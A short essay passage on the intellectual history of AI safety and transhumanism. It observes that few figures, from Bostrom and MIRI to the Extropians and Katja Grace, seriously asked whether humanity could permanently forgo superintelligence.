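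The founders argued much less about whether people should ever give up superintelligence for good. Bostrom's 2002 paper settled the question by definition, and MIRI gave its view in a footnote. The Extropians took for granted that a posthuman future was worth having, so nobody on their mailing list was likely to ask for a defence of it. McKibben did ask for one, and Bostrom answered him seriously about enhancement. Hardly anyone in AI safety has pressed the same question about machines. Grace wanted her colleagues to consider slowing the development of AI that might kill them, but she did not ask whether they could be content without safe AI.
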